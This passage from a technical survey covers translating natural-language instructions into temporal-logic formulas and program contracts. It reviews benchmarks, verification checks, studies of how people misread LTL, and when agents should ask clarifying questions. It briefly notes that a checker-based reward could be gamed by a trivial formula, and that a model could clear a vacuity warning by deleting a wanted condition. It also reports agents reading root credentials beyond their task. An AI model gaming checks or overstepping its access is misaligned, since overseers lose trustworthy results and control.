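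2. **Find examples.** LTLGUARD searches a library of sentences with known formulas and adds the most similar ones to the prompt. The library uses placeholders for the propositions, so the search matches sentences by their structure.
3. **Generate.** Both systems can block any next word or symbol that would break the grammar. In NeuroNL2LTL, the model writes restricted English, such as "always, if a, then eventually not v", and a conventional program converts it to G(a → F ¬v).
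4. **Parse and repair.** LTLGUARD sends a parser's error messages back to the model. NeuroNL2LTL tries small edits, such as adding a missing bracket.
5. **Check the logic.** A solver confirms that at least one behaviour satisfies the formula. NeuroNL2LTL also rejects formulas that every behaviour satisfies, and LTLGUARD looks for conflicts between requirements.

The supervisor's literal formula would pass all these checks, because it is grammatical and some behaviours satisfy it while others don't. The checks don't compare the formula with her sentence, so they would not detect the one-step pause.

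Quansah and Bonnah also trained their model with a reward based on such checks. The reward gives credit for output that parses and for a formula that some but not all behaviours satisfy, and it deducts credit for repairs. A model could earn the full reward by answering every request with "always, a". But this model had already learned from more than 200,000 examples, and leaving out the reward cut its agreement with the reference formulas by over 30% in relative terms. Even with the reward, 86% of the system's formulas passed the logical check but only 28% were equivalent to the reference, so at least 58% passed while meaning something different.

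LTLGUARD's results show a similar gap between form and meaning. With the small model Mistral-7B, the full pipeline raised the share of grammatical formulas on 70 test sentences from 10% to 93%, but the share with the expected meaning rose only from 7% to 39%. The best combination, using Qwen2.5-14B, produced the expected meaning for 79% of the sentences.

### What larger models leave out

Larger models do well without such a pipeline. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real documents, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted different formulas for the same requirement if each captured it.

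| Model | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% |

Two of the 15 requirements account for about two fifths of the failures, and neither is long. One allows a manual override except under two named conditions. Only 17% of the formulas were correct, and four of the six models never got it right. A typical formula had the form

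G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a is the relevant mode, e and h are the excepted conditions, and p means that the override is permitted. When e or h is true, the "if" part is false, so the formula allows p to be true as well. The prohibition has disappeared.

This resembles the weak reading of "unless", but here the missing half is probably part of the literal meaning, because "The override is allowed except during an emergency, and it is allowed then too" sounds like a contradiction.

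Under the other difficult requirement, only the user who started a call can talk, and other users can only listen. Just 27% of the formulas were correct, because the models often covered the caller and omitted the listeners, or the reverse. As with "Move only crate 1", a formula that covers just the other users might have lost a presupposition. But the requirement also specifies what the other users may do, so the models were dropping stated content too.

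### The source of the 39.5% figure

Program contracts are the other common target. A contract combines a *precondition*, which defines the inputs the function must handle, with a *postcondition*, which defines what must be true of the result. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) found that of the GPT-5 contracts that raised no false alarms on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty variant (cited by Dai and colleagues).

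GPT-5 (Chat) was asked for ten contracts for each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval+. A contract passed the first test if an automatic checker, given 60 seconds, found no input on which the correct program violated it. To pass the second test, the contract had to reject all the faulty programs that ChatGPT had written from the same problem description, a median of 55 per problem.

In this experiment, 81.1% of the contracts passed the first test, and 39.5% of those also passed the second. This reading follows the table's caption and the definition of the measure, although one sentence in the paper seems to give 39.5% as the share of all contracts. Probably closer to 32% of all contracts passed both tests. The second test supplied inputs known to expose each fault. When the checker had to find the inputs itself, the figure fell from 39.5% to 29.9%.

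Most of the contracts that weren't too strong were therefore too weak, but they didn't necessarily miss an implicature. In the paper's example, a postcondition for "largest prime factor" requires the result to be a prime factor of n but doesn't require it to be the largest, even though "largest" is in the function's name.

The experiment provides more evidence about presuppositions. "The largest prime factor of n" presupposes that n has prime factors, which is false for n = 1. The full prompt had a marked place for preconditions, which GPT-5 usually filled correctly, and the model passed the first test 81.1% of the time. When prompted only for a postcondition, it passed 13.0% of the time, mainly because its output applied to inputs the function was never meant to handle. The models can apparently identify many such assumptions but leave them out unless the prompt has a place for them. However,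 the function's documentation may state some of the assumptions outright, so the result doesn't show how often a model infers unstated ones.

### Matching the annotator

Most benchmarks supply one reference formula per sentence, so a translation's score depends on how the annotator interpreted the sentence. LTLGUARD's evaluation includes the sentence "The system shall eventually reach a safe state." The reference is G F *safe*, which requires the system to keep returning to safety. The model wrote F *safe*, which a single visit satisfies, and got no credit. If the annotator had also written F *safe*, the same output would have been marked correct, and nobody would have noticed the missing requirement.

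Scoring against a single reference can therefore penalize a model for a reasonable reading that the annotator didn't choose, or reward it for dropping an implicature that the annotator also dropped. The practitioners in Fischbach's survey split almost evenly on whether a condition is necessary, so on a benchmark of conditional sentences, a model could match every reference and still produce formulas that about half of its users would disagree with.

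Andresel and colleagues measured part of this effect by scoring the same 36 formulas twice. When only the expert's reading counted, 18 (50.0%) were correct, and when other plausible readings also counted, 23 (63.9%) were. One of the sentences was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The reference formula requires c if *at least one* of a and b is false, but the model's formula requires it only if *both* are.

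In that test, the researchers had removed library examples that shared a structure with the test sentences. With those examples restored, the strict score was 75.0%, and the model matched the reference for this sentence. Changing the formula stored with the similar example changed the model's output accordingly. This is useful for a company that has settled on one reading for each phrase, but it also means much of the strict score depends on whether the system has been given examples of the annotator's conventions.

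Reference formulas can also be wrong. *VerusEval* (2026) evaluated 13,716 generated contracts for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Of the contracts that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks of their meaning. But the paper also reports 36 possible defects in the benchmark's reference contracts. After one of these contracts was repaired, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

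Researchers know that a sentence can have several good translations into formulas. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) deliberately don't require a single authoritative translation. But they score their tool against one set of formulas, and the simulated user that resolves ambiguities in their tests bases its answers on the same set.

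Testing contracts on faulty programs removes the need for a reference formula, but it still relies on a reference program as the standard for correctness. If "remove duplicates" has two readings and the reference program implements one, a program that implements the other counts as faulty, and a good contract has to reject it.

### Requiring all the readings

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, take a different approach. Their 1,100 sentences are about what agents can achieve, and the target logic writes ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ for "the group A has a strategy that guarantees φ, whatever the others do". Take their example "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." Each of the three rovers might be able to guarantee this alone, or they might only be able to do it by acting together. With h1 to h3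 for each rover being in a hazardous area, the two readings are roughly:

- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ¬h1 ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ G ¬h2 ∧ ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ G ¬h3
- ⟨⟨1, 2, 3⟩⟩ G (¬h1 ∧ ¬h2 ∧ ¬h3)

A model gets credit for an ambiguous sentence only if it produces both readings. GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt, scored 86% on the whole test set but 68% on the 31 ambiguous sentences. The best of the small models the researchers trained for the task scored 63% on those sentences. With so few sentences, the margin of error is about 17 points. Models usually failed by giving only one reading or merging the two. The prompt told them to list every reading, so a tool without that instruction would probably do worse.

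This method stops a model from scoring well by guessing the annotator's preference, but the annotators still decide which readings exist. The paper's appendix describes another reading of the rover sentence, in which there is one particular hazardous area that every rover can avoid, and neither of the required formulas expresses it. The benchmark also covers only grammatical ambiguities, such as scope and ellipsis. An implicature is harder to score this way, because the literal reading of "some" is nearly always available and the question is how likely the speaker was to mean more.

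The scores also depend on which model judges the translations. Models choose different names for the same proposition, so Aruta and colleagues used language models to decide whether two formulas matched. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with human experts 82% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57%, mostly because GPT-5.4 rejected harmless differences in naming, such as "error_state" for "error". GPT-5.4 scored its own translations at 63%, while Llama scored the same translations at 86%.

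### An experiment to measure the loss

None of these evaluations measures how often an implicature or presupposition is lost between the sentence and the formula. An experiment could do so by using the same sentences for people and models, and by comparing formulas on behaviours that separate the readings. For example:

| Instruction | Behaviour | Formula that accepts it | Formula that rejects it |
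|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the conveyor running unless the alarm sounds. | The alarm sounds and the conveyor keeps running. | G(¬a → v) | G(¬a → v) ∧ G(a → ¬v) |
| Move only crate 1. | No crate moves. | G(¬m2 ∧ ¬m3 ∧ ¬m4) | F m1 ∧ G(¬m2 ∧ ¬m3 ∧ ¬m4) |
| If the alarm starts, stop the conveyor. | The conveyor is already off and stays off. | G((e ∧ v) → X ¬v) | G(e → F(v ∧ X ¬v)) |
| Move some of the crates. | All four crates arrive. | F(m1 ∨ m2 ∨ m3 ∨ m4) | F(m1 ∨ m2 ∨ m3 ∨ m4) ∧ ¬(F m1 ∧ F m2 ∧ F m3 ∧ F m4) |

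The experiment would have three parts:

1. People read the instruction and a plain description of the behaviour, and say whether it goes against what the speaker meant. Let H be the share who say that it does.
2. The model answers the same question many times. Let R be the share of its answers that say so.
3. In separate sessions, the model translates the instruction many times, using proposition names that the researchers supply. A program tests each formula on the behaviour. Let W be the share of formulas that reject it.

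H − R then measures how much of the meaning the model fails to recognize, and R − W measures how much it recognizes but doesn't write. Suppose that for "unless" H is 80%, R is 75% and W is 20%. The model would understand the sentence about as well as people do, and nearly all the loss would occur when it writes the formula. In the bottom two rows, people will probably accept the behaviour, so a high W would mean that the model had added a restriction nobody intended. The researchers would have to report these cases separately, because losses and additions could cancel out in an average.

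Fixed names remove the need for a language model as judge, and H measures the spread of opinion instead of relying on a single annotator. The sentences should also appear in different contexts. For example, "If the alarm sounds, stop the conveyor" should yield a higher H as an answer to "When should we stop the conveyor?" than to "What should we do if the alarm sounds?", at least for a behaviour in which the conveyor stops without an alarm. A model that reads every "if" as "only if" would match people only in the first context.

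Asking the model about the behaviour just before it translates the instruction might reduce the loss, much as providing a marked place for preconditions did for GPT-5. Running the third part with and without the question in the same session would measure any reduction.

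## Checking a draft formula against the intended meaning

A translator can test a draft formula by writing a few behaviours on which the possible readings of the instruction differ, deciding which ones the speaker would accept, and checking which ones the formula accepts. It makes sense to do this first because it needs no special software and the results are useful in the later checks.

### Behaviours that separate the readings

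Earlier sections repaired the supervisor's instruction one word at a time. Putting the repairs side by side gives this draft, where e means that the alarm starts at this step, m1 that crate 1 is arriving in the bay, and r that the system reports the conveyor was already off:

G(a → F(m1 ∨ m2 ∨ m3 ∨ m4)) ∧ G(a → X ¬v) ∧ G((e ∧ ¬v) → X r)

The test starts with a behaviour she would surely accept. All four crates are initially outside the bay and the conveyor is running. The alarm sounds at step 1 only. The conveyor is off from step 2, and crate 2 arrives at step 4 and stays. At step 20 the supervisor gives the all-clear and the conveyor starts again. Each row below the first changes one thing.

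| Change | What it tests | Would she accept it? | Literal formula | Draft | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| all four crates arrive | "some" as "not all" | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| the staff also switch the conveyor off at night | "if" as "only if" | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| the conveyor is off from the start, and the system reports it | what "stop" presupposes | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
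| all four crates are in the bay from the start | what "move" presupposes | yes | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| the alarm keeps sounding until step 10 | alarm as state or event | yes | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| no crate moves, but crate 1 is in the bay from the start | the literal meaning of "move" | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| crate 2 leaves again at step 5 | how long the crate stays | no | accepts | accepts | rejects |
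| crate 2 arrives at step 5,000 | promptness | no | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| the conveyor starts again at step 3 | how long "stop" lasts | no | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The literal formula accepts every behaviour, including the four she would refuse. The draft gets five rows wrong, although each of its parts looked reasonable when it was introduced. When the alarm sounds until step 10, the draft requires a crate to arrive at step 10 or later, so crate 2 arrives too early to count. The draft also allows the original one-step pause again, because it keeps the conveyor off only while the alarm sounds, which in this case is a single step.

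To fix the draft, the translator needs two facts from the supervisor: what ends the shutdown, and how long a crate may take. Suppose that her all-clear ends it, written c, and that ten steps are enough. Let F≤10 φ mean that φ is true now or at one of the next ten steps, let B mean that all four crates are in the bay, and let h1 mean that crate 1 arrives and stays until the next all-clear:

h1 = m1 ∧ X(b1 W c)

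With h2 to h4 defined in the same way, the corrected formula is

G((e ∧ ¬B) → F≤10(c ∨ h1 ∨ h2 ∨ h3 ∨ h4)) ∧ G(e → X(¬v W c)) ∧ G((e ∧ ¬v) → X r)

If the alarm starts while a crate is outside, a crate must come in promptly and stay, unless the all-clear comes within the ten steps. The conveyor must be off from the next step until the all-clear. Like the supervisor's instruction, the formula doesn't specify which crates to choose or which of the two actions comes first.

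The formula gets all ten rows right, but the rows cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the alarm cuts out and resumes while everyone is waiting for the all-clear, e becomes true a second time and the formula may require a second crate. She might want that or find it silly.

When a translator has two candidate formulas, software can look for a behaviour that satisfies only one of them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this in a version of LTL with finite behaviours. It starts by trying every behaviour up to a fixed length, from shortest to longest, and can skip those that the environment makes impossible. If none of them separates the formulas, it turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a behaviour step by step and then accepts or rejects it. It then looks for a behaviour that exactly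 one automaton accepts. If there isn't one, the formulas are equivalent.

### Mutating correct outputs

A translator who knows some correct results can produce incorrect ones by altering them. Lahiri turned this into a score for program specifications. Each problem came with three tests, each an input with its correct output. The procedure has two parts:

1. Check that the specification accepts every correct output.
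2. Change each output in up to five ways, and count the share of these mutants that the specification rejects.

Accepting the acceptable behaviours matters as much as rejecting the mutants, because a specification that rejects everything would reject every mutant. If the table's four unacceptable rows serve as mutants, the literal formula rejects none of them, the draft rejects one, and the corrected formula rejects all four. The draft also wrongly rejects two of the six acceptable behaviours.

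The method is good at finding a missing half of a specification or a missing bound, as it did for the shared elements of two arrays. Its results depend on how it makes the mutants. Lahiri changed whole numbers by randomly adding or subtracting up to 10. The faulty specification for the largest difference in a list set no upper limit on the result, so it would reject the subtractions but accept the additions, which are about half of the mutants.

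Some changes to an output only alter a choice that the instruction left to the implementer, such as returning the shared elements as [5, 4] instead of [4, 5]. Counting these outputs as mutants would penalize a formula for leaving the choice open. Lahiri's rules for arrays avoid the problem in this example because they drop or insert elements but never reorder them.

The tests also have to follow the intended reading. GPT-4's specification for "remove duplicates" kept one copy of each number, and it failed only because the tests required any number that appeared more than once to be removed entirely. A few other specifications failed because the tests were wrong. In one test, someone had miscopied the cube of 5 as 25.

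A translator can also apply common mistakes to the formula and check whether the chosen behaviours would catch each one. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes rules for doing this, which generate wrong answers for students from a correct formula. One rule drops a G and another drops an F, so G(e → F h) becomes e → F h or G(e → h). Dropping the G from the conveyor part of the corrected formula leaves e → X(¬v W c), which covers only an alarm that starts at step 0. The last row of the table exposes this mistake, but only because its alarm sounds at step 1.

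### Translating the formula back into English

Someone who can't read LTL can compare the original instruction with an English version of the formula. For the literal formula, a fluent version might be:

> If the alarm sounds, some of the crates end up in the loading bay and the conveyor stops.

This is nearly what the supervisor said, and she would probably approve it. She would infer from "stops" that the conveyor stays off, as she expected her listener to, but the formula doesn't require this. Fluent English restores the implicatures that the formula lost, so comparing it with her instruction hides the loss.

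A useful back-translation describes the least that the formula demands:

> After the alarm sounds, at least one crate is in the bay at some point, possibly because it was there already. The conveyor is off for at least one step, at any time from then on.

Literal English translations of formulas can be hard to understand. The tutor by Prasad and colleagues uses templates for common formulas and translates the rest operator by operator. For F(n → G z), it produces "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which they acknowledge is confusing.

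Back-translation works best for content that is explicit in the instruction. It would show, for example, that a formula about a phone call covers the caller but not the listeners.

The comparison can also run without a person. In *round-trip verification*, a model translates a formula into English and back into logic, and a solver checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. A wrong formula can pass this check, because an accurate description of it translates back into the same formula. Dai and colleagues used the method as a baseline on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. It accepted specifications for 52.0% of the tasks, although the models' initial samples contained a correct one for only 13.0%. The method still filtered out some errors on HumanEval+, where 71% of accepted specifications from Qwen3.6-Flash in reasoning mode were correct, compared with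 42% before filtering.

Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, consider back-translation lossy and have a language model compare the source directly with the Lean code. The model lists parts that are missing, wrong or extra, but does not count an omission if Lean's types already cover it. In the literal formula, the change of place in "move" would be missing, while a ban on moving the fourth crate would be extra. An implicature is harder to audit this way because no phrase in the source corresponds to it, so the model has to infer it before it can flag it as missing.

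Given four attempts at each of 300 competition problems, SAGE produced a statement that compiled and that a model judged faithful for 73.3% of them. A model trained specifically for formalization did so for 42.0%. SAGE also breaks the translation into stages and repairs errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much the audit contributed.

### Formalizing twice

Agreement between several translations is better evidence than one translation that looks right, but only if the translations are independent. The usual method is voting, which involves sampling many formulas from a model, grouping the equivalent ones and choosing the largest group. But samples from the same model tend to repeat its mistakes. When they do, voting picks the shared error, as it did for `can_arrange`, and taking more samples would probably lead to the same choice.

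Dai and colleagues try to break this pattern by making the model write the specification in two languages that divide the problem up differently. They call these *contrapuntal* languages, after the independent melodies of musical counterpoint. The method works like this:

1. The model writes ten valid formulas for the task, called seeds. Some may be wrong.
2. An algorithm cuts each seed into fragments in two different ways. The fragments from one set of cuts become the vocabulary of the first language, and those from the other set become the vocabulary of the second.
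3. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every seed, but never with the same structure.
4. The model formalizes the task ten times in each language.
5. The method accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

The formula a → ¬v means "if the alarm is sounding, the conveyor is off". One language might build it from two pieces, "if the alarm is sounding, then …" and "the conveyor is off". The other might use three, "if … then …", "the alarm is sounding" and "the conveyor is off". The model therefore can't reuse the same layout with different words.

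Using two different languages isn't enough. When the researchers built each language from a random half of the seeds, without controlling the structures, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by a relative 15%.

The full method was tested on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench with GPT-5.4 mini and with Qwen3.6-Flash, with and without reasoning. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the reference program's outputs and rejected every buggy variant of the program.

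| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain in the correct share of accepted specifications, over the strongest baseline | 12.0% | 42.9% |
| Buggy variants rejected | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| Buggy variants rejected, strongest baseline | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification | 29.8% | 8.8% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, voting | 73.3% | 48.8% |
| Tasks with a correct specification among the seeds | 39.2% | 13.0% |

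The gains in the top row are relative, and acceptance is useful evidence that a specification is correct but far from a guarantee. Averaged over the three model settings, about 60% of the accepted specifications on HumanEval+ and 57% on LiveCodeBench were correct under the strictest scoring, which also fails a specification if the solver times out on a correct output. The high rejection rates cover only specifications that accepted all the correct outputs, and a specification counted as incorrect if it accepted even one buggy variant.

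Much of the method's advantage comes from giving no answer when the two languages don't agree. Voting accepted an answer for far more tasks than had a correct seed, so many of those answers must have been wrong. The new method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

The languages reduced shared errors less than one might hope. Among pairs of wrong formulas, the share with the same mistake fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+ and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. The method wrongly accepted a formula in 38.9% of its 216 failures, and most of those cases had no correct seed.

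Both translations can also share a wrong assumption about what the user meant. If a model always takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy, both translations will have that meaning, and the solver will correctly prove them equivalent even if the user meant something else. Likewise, both translations could allow the conveyor to restart when the alarm stops, though the supervisor wants it off until she gives the all-clear. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses language models to judge behaviours that distinguish candidate formulas, but if all the candidates are equivalent, no such behaviours exist and the candidates pass without being judged.

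Disagreement between formulas can be more informative than agreement because it can reveal a gap in the task description. One HumanEval+ task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The description doesn't specify the answer when the word to be rotated is empty. For that case, all ten formulas in one language required "true", while eight of ten in the other required "false". Ordinary voting had chosen "true" without revealing the gap.

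### When a check rejects a good formula

Developers often put such checks in a loop, in which a model revises a formula until it passes all of them. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) shows that adding a check can make the results worse. Let w be the share of problems for which the loop returns a wrong formula that passes, and c the share for which it returns a correct one. If a new check misses a fraction m of those wrong formulas and rejects a fraction f of the correct ones, then for the same sequence of candidates, the new share of wrong formulas that pass is at least m·w and at most w + c·f.

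For example, let w be 20% and c 60%. If the new check misses half of the wrong formulas and rejects a tenth of the correct ones, the loop ends with a wrong formula that passes in 10% to 26% of cases. The share can rise because the loop revises each correct formula the check rejects, and the next candidate to pass may be wrong. A check that never rejects a correct formula can't raise the share.

Xu and colleagues also found that a loop that prioritizes the theorem prover's verdict accepts changes of meaning that its language-model judges have already flagged. A vacuity check needs similar care because a model could clear the warning by deleting a condition the speaker wanted.

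### How people misread LTL

All these checks leave some questions for the user, and the obvious way to settle them is to show the user the formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) give reasons to avoid that. They studied how people understand LTL in four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote questions and answered each other's. The researchers selected the most revealing questions and put them, with some changes, to 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL and, finally, 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The share of wrong answers in the last three rounds was:

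| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was the most error-prone task, even though the questions involved only simple systems, such as three coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive. Participants had no tools to test their answers, which may have raised the error rates.

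The researchers sorted the mistakes with a code book of eleven labels. The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave a G implicit, for example by writing G(x → y) when y should stay true forever after x. Other formulas left out an F, or applied a condition one step too early or too late.

Several mistakes look like the inferences people draw from ordinary sentences. Some participants thought that x U y requires x to stop when y becomes true. "The motor is on until the robot arrives" suggests that the motor then goes off, but the formula allows it to keep running. Others assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula specifies a change. For "The red light is on in exactly one state", even some researchers wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), apparently taking F to pick out the first time the light comes on. In fact, this formula allows the light to flash any number of times before it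 goes off for good.

A supervisor who reviews a formula is likely to read into it the meaning that the translator failed to write down, and so miss the omission.

Some mismatches came from reasonable readings of the English. For "Blue will turn on", the researchers expected F blue, but some participants required the light to be off first. They took "turn on" to imply a change, just as people do with "move". The code book classifies such answers as reasonable variants. There were 18 in the second round and only one in the third, after the researchers had reworded some questions.

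In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, the same group (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) later compared describing and writing formulas with deciding whether a given behaviour satisfies a formula. Deciding was the easiest task for every population they tested. People at a research symposium on temporal logic got 8% of these answers wrong, compared with 20% for describing formulas and 34% for writing them. For students new to LTL, the figures were 27%, 48% and 66%.

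People also tend to approve the specifications they are shown. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether specifications in a related logic would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. The participants averaged 45% accuracy and did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones because they tended to say yes.

### What to put in front of the user

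A user can judge a behaviour without reading any logic. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK that uses this. A language model proposes several formulas, the tool generates behaviours that some formulas allow and others forbid, and the user says which behaviours are right. PICK then drops the formulas that conflict with the answers. In their experiments, this worked significantly better than showing people the candidate formulas, and it also helped reveal cases where none of the candidates was right.

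*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with people who knew essentially no LTL. The candidate formulas were answers that participants had given in the earlier research. People judged a median of eight behaviours when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine. That is a reasonable amount of effort for specifying an alarm system, but too much for every request to a coding assistant.

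In the warehouse example, the supervisor should therefore see the rows of the first table described in plain words, without being told which behaviours each formula allows. The list should mix behaviours that the translator expects her to accept with ones she should refuse, so that the translator can notice if she says yes out of habit. It should also include a few that get the same result under every candidate formula, such as the alarm that cuts out and resumes, because behaviours chosen only to distinguish the candidates may not reveal a mistake they all share.

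## When to ask the user and when to leave a choice open

Most instructions leave out too many details to ask about each one. For any one detail, a translator can infer what the speaker wants, ask her, or leave the choice open. If she would accept every reasonable option, as with which crates to move, the formula should allow them all and she doesn't need to hear about it. If she would reject some of them, the translator has to infer or ask, depending on how likely the best guess is to be right, how serious a mistake would be, and how disruptive it would be to ask.

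### The break-even point for a question

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called Build What I Mean, which sets point penalties for asking and for guessing wrong. Language models build structures from coloured blocks, following instructions that sometimes leave out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker asks for three green blocks in a stack and then for a yellow stack next to it, without saying how high. The natural guess is that the yellow stack also has three blocks. A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per instruction, which loses 5 points.

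If the guess is right with probability p, the expected scores are:

- Guessing: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.
- Asking: 10 − 5 = 5, provided that the answer settles the matter.

Asking and guessing are equally good at p = 0.75, so asking is better when the guess is less likely than that to be right. More generally, let D be the difference in value between a right and a wrong result, and c the value lost by asking. Asking is better when 1 − p > c/D. If a mistake were ten times as serious, with D = 200 instead of 20, asking would be better unless the guess was at least 97.5% likely to be right.

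Sometimes the user's answer leaves doubt. If the model is right with probability q after hearing it, asking is worthwhile only when q − p > c/D. In the benchmark, this means the answer must raise the model's chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points. A vague question can therefore be not worth asking even when the model's guess is poor.

The same reasoning limits the value of asking about "some of the crates". With the RSA probabilities and losses used earlier, the best formula had an expected loss of 1.17 at α = 1 and 0.18 at α = 4. A full answer from the supervisor would reduce that loss to zero, so asking makes sense only if the burden on her is smaller than the expected loss her answer would remove.

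### A reliable speaker and an unreliable one

Each model works with two speakers, who give 20 instructions each and leave something out of 12 of them. Pia omits only what the context supplies, so the contextual guess is always right. For Lisa it is right in 4 cases out of 12. The scores for those instructions, assuming no building errors, would be:

| | Always guess | Always ask |
|---|---|---|
| Pia | 120 | 60 |
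| Lisa | −40 | 60 |

The best policy is to guess with Pia and ask Lisa. The model has to learn this from feedback, which reveals the intended structure after each attempt. Asking doesn't slow learning, because the answer also shows whether the guess would have been right.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct | Points implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
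| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

The last column applies the benchmark's scoring to the other three. A flawless builder would score 340 with the best policy, 280 by asking about every omission and 240 by never asking. All three models scored lower than a flawless builder who never asks, and GPT-5.1 scored higher than Gemini despite having the lowest accuracy. Gemini asked about nearly every omission and always received correct answers, so most of its mistakes probably came from placing the blocks.

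None of the models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. In a separate experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 instead of asking questions, and GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. GPT-5.1 apparently detected that Lisa was unreliable but made little use of this when asking questions.

People did adjust how often they asked questions depending on the speaker. The 40 human participants who asked at least one question asked on 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's. They lost no points by asking and got no answers, so these rates aren't comparable with the models', but the difference between the speakers is still informative.

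### Omissions that agents don't notice

Newer models have since replaced all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of these, from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families, in *AM-Bench*, after removing different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks. The models asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when a restriction was missing. Without the restriction, they completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, and every completed run broke a rule. For example, when asked to create a storage bucket, agents read the root credentials.

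Scoring an agent against unstated rules is harsh, and some of the rules may have been impossible to guess. But a sensible employee wouldn't open root credentials without a reason. Under the break-even rule, an agent that never suspects a restriction treats p as 1, so making questions easier to ask won't get it to ask.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing from the instructions, but only from zero to 3.2% when restrictions were missing. The software around the model strongly affected how often agents asked. With one program, they asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three.

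An agent that notices an omission can also state an assumption and carry on. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that research agents usually missed omissions, but when they noticed one, they usually took this approach. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the problem. The researchers suggest this may be because the omissions the agents noticed were more serious. A stated assumption helps only if someone reads it and can correct it.

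A translator should ask the user before anyone designs or proves anything against the formula. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions on office tasks, but its first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions.

### Choosing the question

Prompting a model to ask for clarification isn't enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models that were only prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper proposes rewarding when to ask and how to ask separately during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the exchange shifts the model's probability towards the user's true goal. Computing that score requires the true goal, which isn't available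 during translation.

A tool called TiCoder needs only a set of candidate programs. As Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe it, the procedure is:

1. A language model writes candidate programs and tests. Each test is an input with a proposed output.
2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It scores each test by dividing the smaller group of candidates, those that pass or those that fail, by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all candidates agree scores 0.
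4. It shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether the output is right.
5. It removes the candidates that conflict with the answer, and repeats.

Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. In one test, the proposed output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] is [2, 2]. A user who rejects it tells the tool that each shared element should appear only once, without having to think of the question or read any code. Users can also report a failed presupposition by answering "undefined" when the function isn't meant for the input, such as −4 for a square root function. The tool then keeps all the candidates.

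Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 industry professionals and PhD students. In each task, participants looked for the one correct program among five suggestions. They judged correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, when they first said whether two proposed tests were right. Part of the gain probably came from having fewer programs to check, since correct answers about the tests removed one or two of the five.

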